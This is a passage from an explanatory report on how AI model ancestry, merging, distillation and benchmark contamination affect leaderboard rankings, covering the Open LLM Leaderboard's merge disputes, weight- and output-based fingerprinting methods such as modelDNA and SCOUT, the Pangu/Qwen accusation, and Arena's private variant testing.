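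Checkpoints need to be close together in training to merge well. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) tested all 55 pairs of eleven checkpoints from Baichuan 2, a Chinese model. Merging the checkpoints from 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens gave a score of 56.65% on a Chinese knowledge test, compared with 54.98% for the later checkpoint alone. Merging distant checkpoints could reduce the score sharply.

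It would be odd to call such an average a new model, because it has no outside ancestor and no new training data, and it replaces a step that nobody would count as a separate model. Merging specialists is less clear. According to He and colleagues, Cohere built Command A by combining separately trained specialists, while Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings. Command A is still one company's product, but each specialist had its own training stage, and a lineage that left those stages out would omit the source of some of the model's abilities. Merging alone doesn't settle whether a model is new, but a law that counts training compute still needs a rule for adding up the parents' compute.

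### Small merges at the top of the leaderboard

Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in summer 2023, and it quickly became the standard ranking for open models, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*. The leaderboard ran every submitted model on the same public tests, which soon included GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (which tests common sense). Because the questions were public, they could end up in training data by accident or on purpose.

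Within months, merges of 7-billion-weight models, many of them derived from Mistral 7B, were outranking models up to ten times their size. In ajibawa-2023's *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a user complained that developers put great effort into fine-tuning models, only for others to merge them and take the top places. Another user objected that no Mistral 7B merge deserved to rank above models with 70 billion weights.

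In rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user traced the history of una-cybertron, a widely copied ancestor of merged models. Someone merged a version of una-cybertron into another model, and a second developer fine-tuned the result and released it as Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its high score made it a popular ingredient, and many other merges contained it by the time it disappeared from Hugging Face. Maxime Labonne, who wrote popular guides to merging, said he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models. He had begun building new merges from cleaner parents.

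The evidence against this line's earliest ancestor was incomplete. Maintainers had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron as contaminated, but Marcoroni descended from version 2, which they had not flagged. The suspicion rested partly on a dataset that both versions had used.

The case of Turdus was clearer, because the developer of its predecessor, Garrulus, openly acknowledged contaminating that model with WinoGrande data for research, and he described Turdus as a less contaminated version. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges that contained either model, including merges of merges. He wrote that every 7-billion-weight model above a certain place on the leaderboard appeared to be contaminated. A maintainer flagged the models he named.

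### What was established and what was conjecture

Maintainers had direct evidence for some of the contamination. HDiffusion, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, reported that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained TruthfulQA questions and listed models trained on them or descended from models that were. A maintainer ran a detection tool and announced that the tested models were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. The list also included SOLAR, but its developer turned out to have used a cleaned copy of one dataset, so a model's ancestry was a good reason to test it but not proof of contamination.

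Even the contamination test results were uncertain. In *Discussion thread*, where users and maintainers compared detection methods, one user spent a day trying to reproduce a reported contamination score of 0.96 on TruthfulQA for the model Trinity, but never got above 0.75. Another user got 0.35 with Mistral 7B as the reference model, and concluded that Trinity was no more contaminated than the average Mistral derivative. The maintainers acknowledged that detection was difficult and that they were still looking for a good method.

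A model can also inherit contamination from its base. In *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, maintainers reported a 99% chance that the model named in the title was contaminated on GSM8K. Its developer, fblgit, denied adding any training data. He ran the contamination-detection tool on the model's ancestors, including Yi-34B, and reported signs of contamination in them too. If he had added no training data, he wasn't to blame, but the model's GSM8K score was still unreliable. Flagging his model but not its ancestors would also have made the ranking unfair to him.

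A user called Phil337 made the fullest case, in *Discussion thread*, that contamination also adds up when models are merged. He argued that nearly every fine-tuned model has accidentally seen some test questions, and that merging two models whose scores are each inflated by 1.5 points produces a model whose score is inflated by closer to 3. He estimated that repeated merging and fine-tuning inflated scores by 5 to 8 points. He based his argument on his own trials, in which merges seemed much weaker than their scores implied.

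This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. If both parents had memorised the same answers, averaging their weights would add no new ones. The boost could approach 3 points only if the parents had memorised different answers and both sets survived when merging halved each task vector. One could test this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on different halves of a benchmark, merging them, and comparing the merged model's scores on both halves with its score on new questions. Nobody in the discussion reported doing this.

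Selection could also have raised the scores. Users merged the highest-ranked models, and some released several versions within days to gain a fraction of a point. Anyone who keeps picking the best scorer on the same questions will favour models that did well on them by luck, even if none had memorised an answer. Hitit and colleagues picked parents at random and gained only about 1 point on a set of tests that overlapped with the leaderboard's. Merging alone therefore seems unlikely to have produced gains of 5 points or more, but this result doesn't show how much of the rest came from contamination, selection or better parents.

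### Hidden by default

The leaderboard's maintainers added a tag for merges and later hid tagged models from the default view. Some users then removed the tag to get their models back into that view. Clémentine Fourrier (clefourrier), the lead maintainer, announced in *Announcement* that the leaderboard now automatically flagged merges that lacked the tag. Developers could remove the flag by adding the tag.

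For this rule, Fourrier defined a merge as a model whose parents' weights no longer exist separately, or any model fine-tuned from a merge. She excluded combinations that keep each parent's weights intact and switch between them. One user objected that anything made from two or more models was a merge, and another listed about 40 models near the top that he thought lacked the proper tag or flag. The rule also affected people who had hidden nothing. Walmart-the-bag, whose merge's page named both parents, complained in *False Flagging* that he had published it before the tag existed.

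The main objection came from gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. He had reached first place several times, but the leaderboard's default settings hid his models along with flagged and deleted ones. He argued that this made an honest practice look shady. Phil337 agreed that the stigma was unfortunate, since most merges were well meant and his own favourite model was a merge.

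Fourrier replied that it was almost impossible to trace a merge's lineage clearly. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows the fine-tuning data and the base model, but the leaderboard now had merges of merges of deleted models, which were easy to contaminate by accident. She added that after several rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good test results often did not carry over to actual use. This last claim is more modest than the theory that contamination adds up, and doesn't depend on it.

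Her reply is a good reason to treat merges with caution, but gate369 was right about the stigma. In kno10's *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, MistralTrix's developer thought the maintainers had presumed the model guilty because of its ancestors. Fourrier told him they had not flagged it and that it was missing from the main view only because it was a merge. The records were also fragile. Two of the model's ancestors had flags, but the linked page no longer explained why, and Fourrier suspected a wrong link or an edited comment.

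Labeling each model's ancestry would have been fairer than using a single hidden category. Fourrier had wanted to show each model's level, with 0 for a pretrained model, 1 after one round of fine-tuning or merging, and so on. But this would have relied on uploaders to report their models' parents honestly, because the leaderboard's checks did not include tools that recover a merge's recipe from its weights.

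In 2024, Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests with harder ones, partly because of contamination. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved as many as 59 places, and a 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model took the lead. Fblgit, whose own model the maintainers had flagged earlier, complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that people were still submitting merges as ordinary models. A maintainer agreed that running a merging script was different from paying for the compute to train a large model, and asked for examples. In March 2025, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced the leaderboard's retirement and directed users to rankings run by others.

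## How can undisclosed ancestry be detected?

The Open LLM Leaderboard relied on developers to name their models' parents, and many didn't. Someone who doubts a developer's account can look for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern that a model keeps through later training. The best place to look is the model's weights, if the developer has published them. If the model is available only as an online service, an investigator has to work from its answers. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so finding an undisclosed teacher also means comparing answers.

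### Comparing weights

Many different sets of weights work about equally well, so two pretraining runs that start from different random numbers end with very different weights. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes relatively few, small changes to one finished set. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes, a model fine-tuned from it. The models were so similar that the researchers' tool, modelDNA, misclassified Nous-Hermes as a copy of Llama 2 in a different number format.

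For two models with weights *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ,

cosine = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²)

If the models are unrelated, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ have the same sign about half the time, so the positive and negative products mostly cancel. With *n* independent weights, the cosine is typically about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.0014 for 500,000 weights. Even a cosine of 0.1 would then be very hard to explain by chance. But the calculation pairs each weight with the one in the same position in the other model, so it only works on matrices of the same shape.

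Models of different shapes can be compared by how the spread of their weights varies from layer to layer. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measure this spread in each layer's four attention matrices, which let a model draw on earlier words in a text. They calculate the standard deviation of each matrix's weights and plot it layer by layer, giving one spread curve for each of the four kinds of matrix. They then calculate how strongly two models' curves correlate, stretching the shorter curve if the models have different numbers of layers.

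Suppose one kind of matrix has spreads of 0.020, 0.024, 0.022 and 0.030 in Alder's four layers. If fine-tuning raises each spread by 0.001, Alder-Math's curve has the same shape as Alder's and the correlation between them is 1. An unrelated model with spreads of 0.018, 0.021, 0.026 and 0.027 has a correlation of 0.69 with Alder, mainly because both curves tend to rise in later layers. An investigator therefore has to compare a suspicious correlation with those of unrelated models, not with zero.

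Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents. The curves of Llama 3.1 70B and NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of it were virtually identical. Curves also stayed similar when Alibaba converted a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative sets of weights in some layers and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights.

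Comparing weights can also test what a developer openly claims about a model's parentage. In September 2024, the developer of Reflection 70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tuned model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, users discredited the claims by comparing its weights with those of other models.

### Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted on GitHub the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which accused Huawei of converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further, instead of starting from scratch. Pangu has 72 billion weights and Qwen has 14 billion, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

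The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B for the four kinds of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had very similar curves for their feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after attention has combined information from several tokens.

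Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying that Pangu was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It also said that its developers had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute.

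A correlation of 0.927 is good evidence that the two models have something in common that most pairs don't, but it doesn't show that they share weights. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models of several sizes. Alibaba presumably pretrained at least some of these separately, so similar training methods may be enough to produce a correlation close to 0.9. Huawei's use of open-source code could have made its methods more like Alibaba's, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether that could explain the 0.927 correlation.

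The correlation is also the same whichever model came first, so the case that Pangu descends from Qwen, and not the reverse, depends on their release dates. The correlation can't show what anyone at Huawei knew, so Yoon and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they suggest that the main contributors were probably aware of misconduct.

Yoon and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of weights in matching positions, which would be more convincing because unrelated models have cosine similarities near zero. Even that comparison might be hard to interpret, since Huawei's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, which could have changed the weights substantially. Huawei could offer strong evidence by releasing early checkpoints that show the weights developing from random numbers. Without such evidence, descent from Qwen is a plausible but unestablished explanation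 of the similarity. People later raised similar suspicions about models from the South Korean companies Naver and Upstage.

### A scan that can end without a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly because of the Pangu dispute, and released it in July 2026 so that anyone could repeat such a comparison. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, but modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of it, in about two minutes. It can do this because each file starts with an index of its matrices, and Hugging Face lets users download selected parts of a file.

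modelDNA samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. It chooses their positions using only the matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from two models of the same shape line up weight for weight. It then calculates the samples' cosines and spread curves. It also compares the short lists of numbers that rescale or shift values within each layer, and the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions.

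A formula combines these four comparisons into a probability that the models are related. If a comparison is impossible, the tool substitutes the average result for unrelated pairs, so missing data can't create a match. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive but not conclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious settings because they consider a false accusation worse than missing a related model.

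The tool was tested on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parentage, with eight candidate base models for each. Only 13 of the models were scored, and the tool ranked the true parent first for all 13, with a probability of at least 0.94. The highest probability among the 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66, which would have led only to an inconclusive verdict. This score contradicts the paper's statement that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90.

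The tool couldn't fully handle the other two models. One was SOLAR, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match and noted the difference in layer count, but "no match" didn't mean that SOLAR was independent. The other was a quantized copy in a format that the tool can't unpack. The tool gave no verdict, though it ranked the true parent first using the parts it could read.

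These are good results for a small test. The test found no false matches among the 107 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were independent of one another, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, scanning 1,000 unrelated pairs would produce nearly 30 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir set the probability formula using artificial examples, and they advise users to trust the rankings more than the exact probabilities.

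### Recovering a merge's ingredients

When the weights are available and the likely parents are known, modelDNA can often estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. The leaderboard's maintainer had called it almost impossible to trace a merge's lineage clearly. The estimate is possible because a typical merge's weights are close to a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so a sample of them is close to the same weighted sum of the parents' samples.

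Write *y* for the merged model's sample, *x*₀ for the base's and *x*ᵢ for that of the *i*-th parent. The tool requires all the proportions, including the base's, to add up to 1, which lets it solve

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)

Without the subtraction, many different mixtures would fit *y* almost equally well, because models fine-tuned from one base have almost identical weights. Their task vectors usually point in quite different directions, which makes the contributions easier to tell apart.

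In the earlier example, one weight's entry was +0.04 in Alder-Math's task vector and −0.02 in Alder-Chat's, and the same weight was 0.01 higher in Alder-Blend than in Alder. This gives 0.04β₁ − 0.02β₂ = 0.01, which has many solutions. If a second weight gives 0.01β₁ + 0.05β₂ = 0.03, the only solution to both equations is β₁ = β₂ = 0.5. With about 500,000 sampled weights, no solution fits every equation exactly, so the tool uses least squares to find the proportions with the smallest total squared error.

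Bin Adil and Aamir tested a tool that estimates the proportions in which parent models were merged. For Monarch-7B, it recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 that the developer had published. But it did not certify the model as a merge, because using several parents instead of the best single one reduced the unexplained difference by only 22%. The tool requires 30%, since an ordinary fine-tuned model with the same base can reach about 25% by chance. For another merge, NeuralPipe, the reduction was 78%, and the tool also recovered how the proportions varied between layers.

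The tool can give a misleading result when the list of candidate ancestors is incomplete. AlphaMonarch descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch a proportion of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, one grandparent got 0.44. That number reflects more distant ancestry, not a proportion used to make AlphaMonarch.

Someone could exploit this kind of resemblance to claim credit falsely. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who presents a model's grandparent as its direct parent in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. Their method checks whether the difference between the weights of a model and its claimed parent is consistent with the difference in their responses to test inputs. They describe this consistency as necessary for descent, so failing the check counts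 against a claimed parent, but passing it is not proof. The method can also use evidence that outsiders often lack, such as the parent's weights from before its training began.

### Testing a model through its answers

An investigator who can't see a model's weights can still test how it continues a text. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short, random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and count how often both answers start with the same token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue with "be".

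Even unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also send the prompts to control models, which should be similar in purpose to the possible parent but not ancestors of the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with Alder on 38% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 30%. The test statistic is

*z* = (0.38 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 1000) ≈ 3.8

Here 0.34 is the average of the two rates. If the suspect were no closer to Alder than to the control, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tests. With only 100 prompts, *z* would be about 1.2, and chance would produce such a gap about 12% of the time, which is too often to draw a conclusion.

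The suspect model has to agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. Nikolić and colleagues adjust the thresholds for the number of comparisons to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. But this accounts only for chance in the sampling of prompts. Two medical models might agree unusually often because they were trained on similar texts, and more prompts would only make that similarity clearer.

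The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real cases (its recall). They got similar accuracy from about 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the possible parents and controls gave varied answers.

On a group of models with 1 to 4 billion weights, increasing the number of random prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 81% to 89% but lowered precision from 100% to 98%. With 2,000 prompts, the test could detect weak similarities, some of which were unrelated to descent.

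The choice of controls mattered much more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for this group and below 10% for a more varied group of smaller models. Compared against a general-purpose control, two coding models look suspiciously alike just because both write code. Judging such a test therefore requires knowing which controls the tester used, as well as how many prompts.

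### Recognising a teacher's writing

Jang and colleagues try to identify a student model's teacher by looking for the teacher's grammatical habits in the student's text. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the student and from a list of possible teachers.

SCOUT labels each word in the first 2,000 characters of an answer with its part of speech, so "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. It counts every sequence of three to five labels and averages the counts over many answers to make a profile of each possible teacher. It discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between the possible teachers, then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

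Some models write in such an ordinary way that almost any text is close to theirs. To correct for this, SCOUT calculates

score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of those candidates' distances

and picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose a student's distance from R1 is 0.30, while the other candidates are 0.50 from R1 on average, with a spread of 0.10. R1's score is −2. The same student might be only 0.28 from a second candidate, but if the others average 0.35 with a spread of 0.07, that candidate's score is −1. SCOUT would choose R1 because the student is unusually close to it.

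In the main test, SCOUT identified R1 as an ancestor of all twelve models descended from two of DeepSeek's R1 students, whether the prompts were mathematics problems or ordinary requests. It did not identify R1 as an ancestor of the two Qwen base models those students were built from. In ten of the twelve descendants, the habits had survived later training that included no more of R1's answers. An older method that uses similar patterns identified nine of the twelve from their answers to mathematics problems, but only one from answers to ordinary requests.

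R1 was always one of the ten candidates in this test, and SCOUT had to choose one of them, so the result doesn't show what would have happened with these twelve models if R1 had been missing. Jang and colleagues tested that situation only on small students they had just trained. There, SCOUT could decline to name a teacher if the top two candidates were too close. With the true teacher on the list, it correctly identified the teacher for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students. With the teacher removed, it declined every time. This is encouraging, but these students had no later training to blur the evidence, and only three wrong candidates remained.

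SCOUT is much less reliable when the candidate list includes close relatives of the teacher. In another test, it identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models trained on R1's answers when the list had the original ten candidates. When the researchers tested each model again with the other six added to the list, it identified R1 for only one. A match is therefore better evidence that the teacher belongs to a group of related models than that it is one particular model.

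Later training on another teacher's answers can also hide the original teacher. After enough of this training, SCOUT identified the newer teacher every time. When the researchers removed the newer teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified the original no more often than it would by chance. Failing to detect a teacher is therefore poor evidence that a developer never used it.

Even a correct match doesn't show how the teacher's text reached the student. The student's developer may have collected the teacher's answers on purpose, or the student may have been trained on web pages that contain them or on the output of another student. Which of these happened matters a great deal in the dispute over Chinese models.

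### Shared ancestry and copied ability

Evidence that one model descends from another doesn't show how much ability the descendant inherited. Alder-Math could have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with Alder, but that wouldn't mean 99% of its skill came from Alder. If Pangu did begin with Qwen's weights, Huawei's training on 13 trillion tokens could still have produced much of its ability.

A match in writing style is weaker evidence that a model has copied another's abilities. For example, SCOUT might well have identified ChatGPT as the teacher of Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models, which had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

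A developer may have built on another model even when tests find no match, because heavy later training can make the parent hard to recognise and deliberate alteration can weaken fingerprints.

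## How does the counting rule change rankings and trends?

Anyone who compiles results and knows that two models are related has to decide whether to count them as one model or two. A leaderboard that counts every release favors developers who release many versions. A graph of progress that does the same can make one good base model look like a dozen separate advances.

### Why related models count for less

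Relatives' scores are similar enough that a model's family helps to predict its results. For *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) took 2,934 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 60% of them fine-tuned or merged. Their method gives each model and each test question a list of numbers, and it predicts a right answer when the two lists match well. It also adds a penalty that keeps the lists of parents and children close together:

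penalty = Σ |*m*ᵤ − *m*ᵥ|²

Here *m*ᵤ and *m*ᵥ are the lists for two models, and the sum runs over every pair with a recorded link. According to the abstract, using lineage raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. On 200 test models from across the leaderboard, the method's correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for a predictor that used only a model's architecture, size and type. Simply averaging the results of a model's recorded relatives gave 0.52.

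Related models are more alike in some abilities than in others. Among models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, the average result of a model's relatives had a correlation of 0.61 with the model's own result on a test of multi-step reasoning, but only 0.18 on a test of following instructions, an ability that fine-tuning often changes. These figures are rough because they come from 18 test models.

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for such resemblance. Take *n* models in families of *m*, where each score has variance σ² and the scores of any two relatives have correlation ρ. The variance of one family's total is *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², because each pair of relatives adds the variation they share. The variance of the average over all *n* models is then σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent models would give the same variance if their number were

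effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 40 models in four families of ten and a correlation of 0.8 within each family, the effective number of independent models is 40/8.2, or about 5. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is about 4.5 points, but treating all 40 models as independent would give 1.6. Doubling every family to 20 models would raise the effective number only from 4.88 to 4.94, while adding a fifth family of ten would raise it to 6.1.

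The formula assumes that the families are unrelated, but distillation can make that false. Some of DeepSeek's R1 students started from Alibaba's weights and others from Meta's, but they all have the same teacher, R1.

Shared ancestry helps researchers compare two ways of fine-tuning. If two models' scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 cuts that variance to a fifth of its value for unrelated models. Forty derivatives of four base models can therefore be good evidence about fine-tuning even when they are poor evidence about AI models in general.

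### Entering many variants and showing the best

A developer can also test many related models and publish only one of them. Even if the variants are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest is probably too high. If chance typically moves a score by *s* points, the highest score among two equally good variants will be on average 0.56*s* above their true level. With ten variants the average excess is about 1.5*s*, and with 27 it is about 2*s*.

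This practice caused a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a site later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also on the site.

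They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their estimates of the benefit from more variants come from simulations and are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

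Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of the time. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was noise.

That is true, but picking the best score is misleading because of ordinary noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, which suggests *s* was about 10. A developer who tested 27 equally good variants to that precision and kept the winner would start with a rating about 20 points too high. New votes would correct this gradually. If the final rating combined 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it, about half of the excess would remain. A rating based only on the new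 votes would remove it entirely.

Arena also argues that testing helps developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should. When variants really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. But a developer with 27 attempts still has an advantage over one with a single attempt, and the winner may be better only at pleasing the site's voters.

The model tested on a leaderboard can differ from the one released, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's entry on LMArena was an experimental version, and the version that people could download was not yet listed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the downloadable version as a separate entry and promised to change its rules.

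Arena last updated its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in April 2026. A developer that wants a public score just before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. Arena treats pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Any developer can still test several variants privately, within the limits of Arena's capacity. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public cap, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score. The rules include neither, and Arena still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

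### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data without including any real test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike contamination, but it makes comparisons misleading.

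They ran 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores rise with compute at a rate α once compute passes the threshold *c*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The researchers treated each model family as one group when they calculated statistical significance, to account for similarities between models in the same family.

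The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also produced such a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of each larger older model, and the copies outscored the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further training removed the lead. On two other tests, newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mainly from familiarity with the format, since memorised answers would not explain a lead that appeared when only the format changed.

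The mathematics result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 problems can teach a model both mathematics and what the test looks like. If a newer model learned the same mathematical skills in pretraining, its original lead was a real advantage, even though other models could catch up with little extra training.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained an adapter for each model on each benchmark's training questions, chose the best version using separate validation questions, and tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

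Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better in 76% of cases before the training and 88% after, on average.

Giving all the models the same training changed some of their ranks a lot. On Natural Questions Open, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen1.5-14B rose from 50th, one place below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million weights, to 14th. Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked first both before and after the training, while its instruction-tuned version rose from 17th to second. Much of the gap between the two Gemma models on this test evidently came from how they had learned to answer, which a little training could change.

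One objection is that people use models as their developers release them. Somebody who asks Qwen1.5-14B a question gets the model that ranked 50th, and its potential helps them little unless they can train it. Equal preparation could also remove much of Alder-Math's lead over Alder, even though that lead is what a buyer would be paying for. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use, and they recommend their method for choosing a model to adapt.

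Testing models before fine-tuning may serve that purpose with less work. Among base models, rankings by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning agreed well with test rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. The base-model result supports Cursor's decision to compare possible bases partly by how well they predicted its own code.

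Equal preparation is also impossible when a company won't let outsiders train its model, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models by reinforcement learning, without questions that have worked answers. This also made the rankings on two mathematics tests more consistent, but the tester must still be able to train the model.

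### One table under three rules

A model's rank on Natural Questions Open after equal preparation depends on what counts as an entry. The table gives the places of a selection of the 61 models when the ranking includes every release, only the best model from each base, or only the best model from each developer. Each pretrained size and version counts as a separate base.

| Model | Developer | One per release | One per base | One per developer |
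| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Google | 2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | Alibaba | 4 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Meta | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 6 | 4 | – |
| Gemma-7B | Google | 8 | 5 | – |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 01.AI | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI | 33 | 18 | 5 |
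| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | OpenAI | 49 | 28 | 6 |

The counting rule doesn't change the order of any two models, but it changes their places a great deal. 01.AI can truthfully claim 17th, 11th or fourth place for the same model, depending on the rule. OpenAI places sixth with GPT-2, a model from 2019, because the table includes only six developers. Zhang and colleagues tested none of OpenAI's newer models, so that place doesn't reflect them. They also settled near-ties in whatever way made two benchmarks' rankings agree best, so a difference of one place means little.

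Someone choosing a model to download needs the full list of releases, because an instruction-tuned version may suit them better than its base. A list with one entry per base model is better for choosing what to fine-tune or studying which kinds of pretraining work. A list with one entry per developer suits a comparison of companies, but it needs a date and a size limit to be fair.

### How evaluators count now

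Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. It also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and leaves out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

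Ho and colleagues avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, including the many systems with special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. When a model had several results on a benchmark under different settings, they kept the highest. This reduces duplicates, but it favours models tested in more ways, as private testing does.

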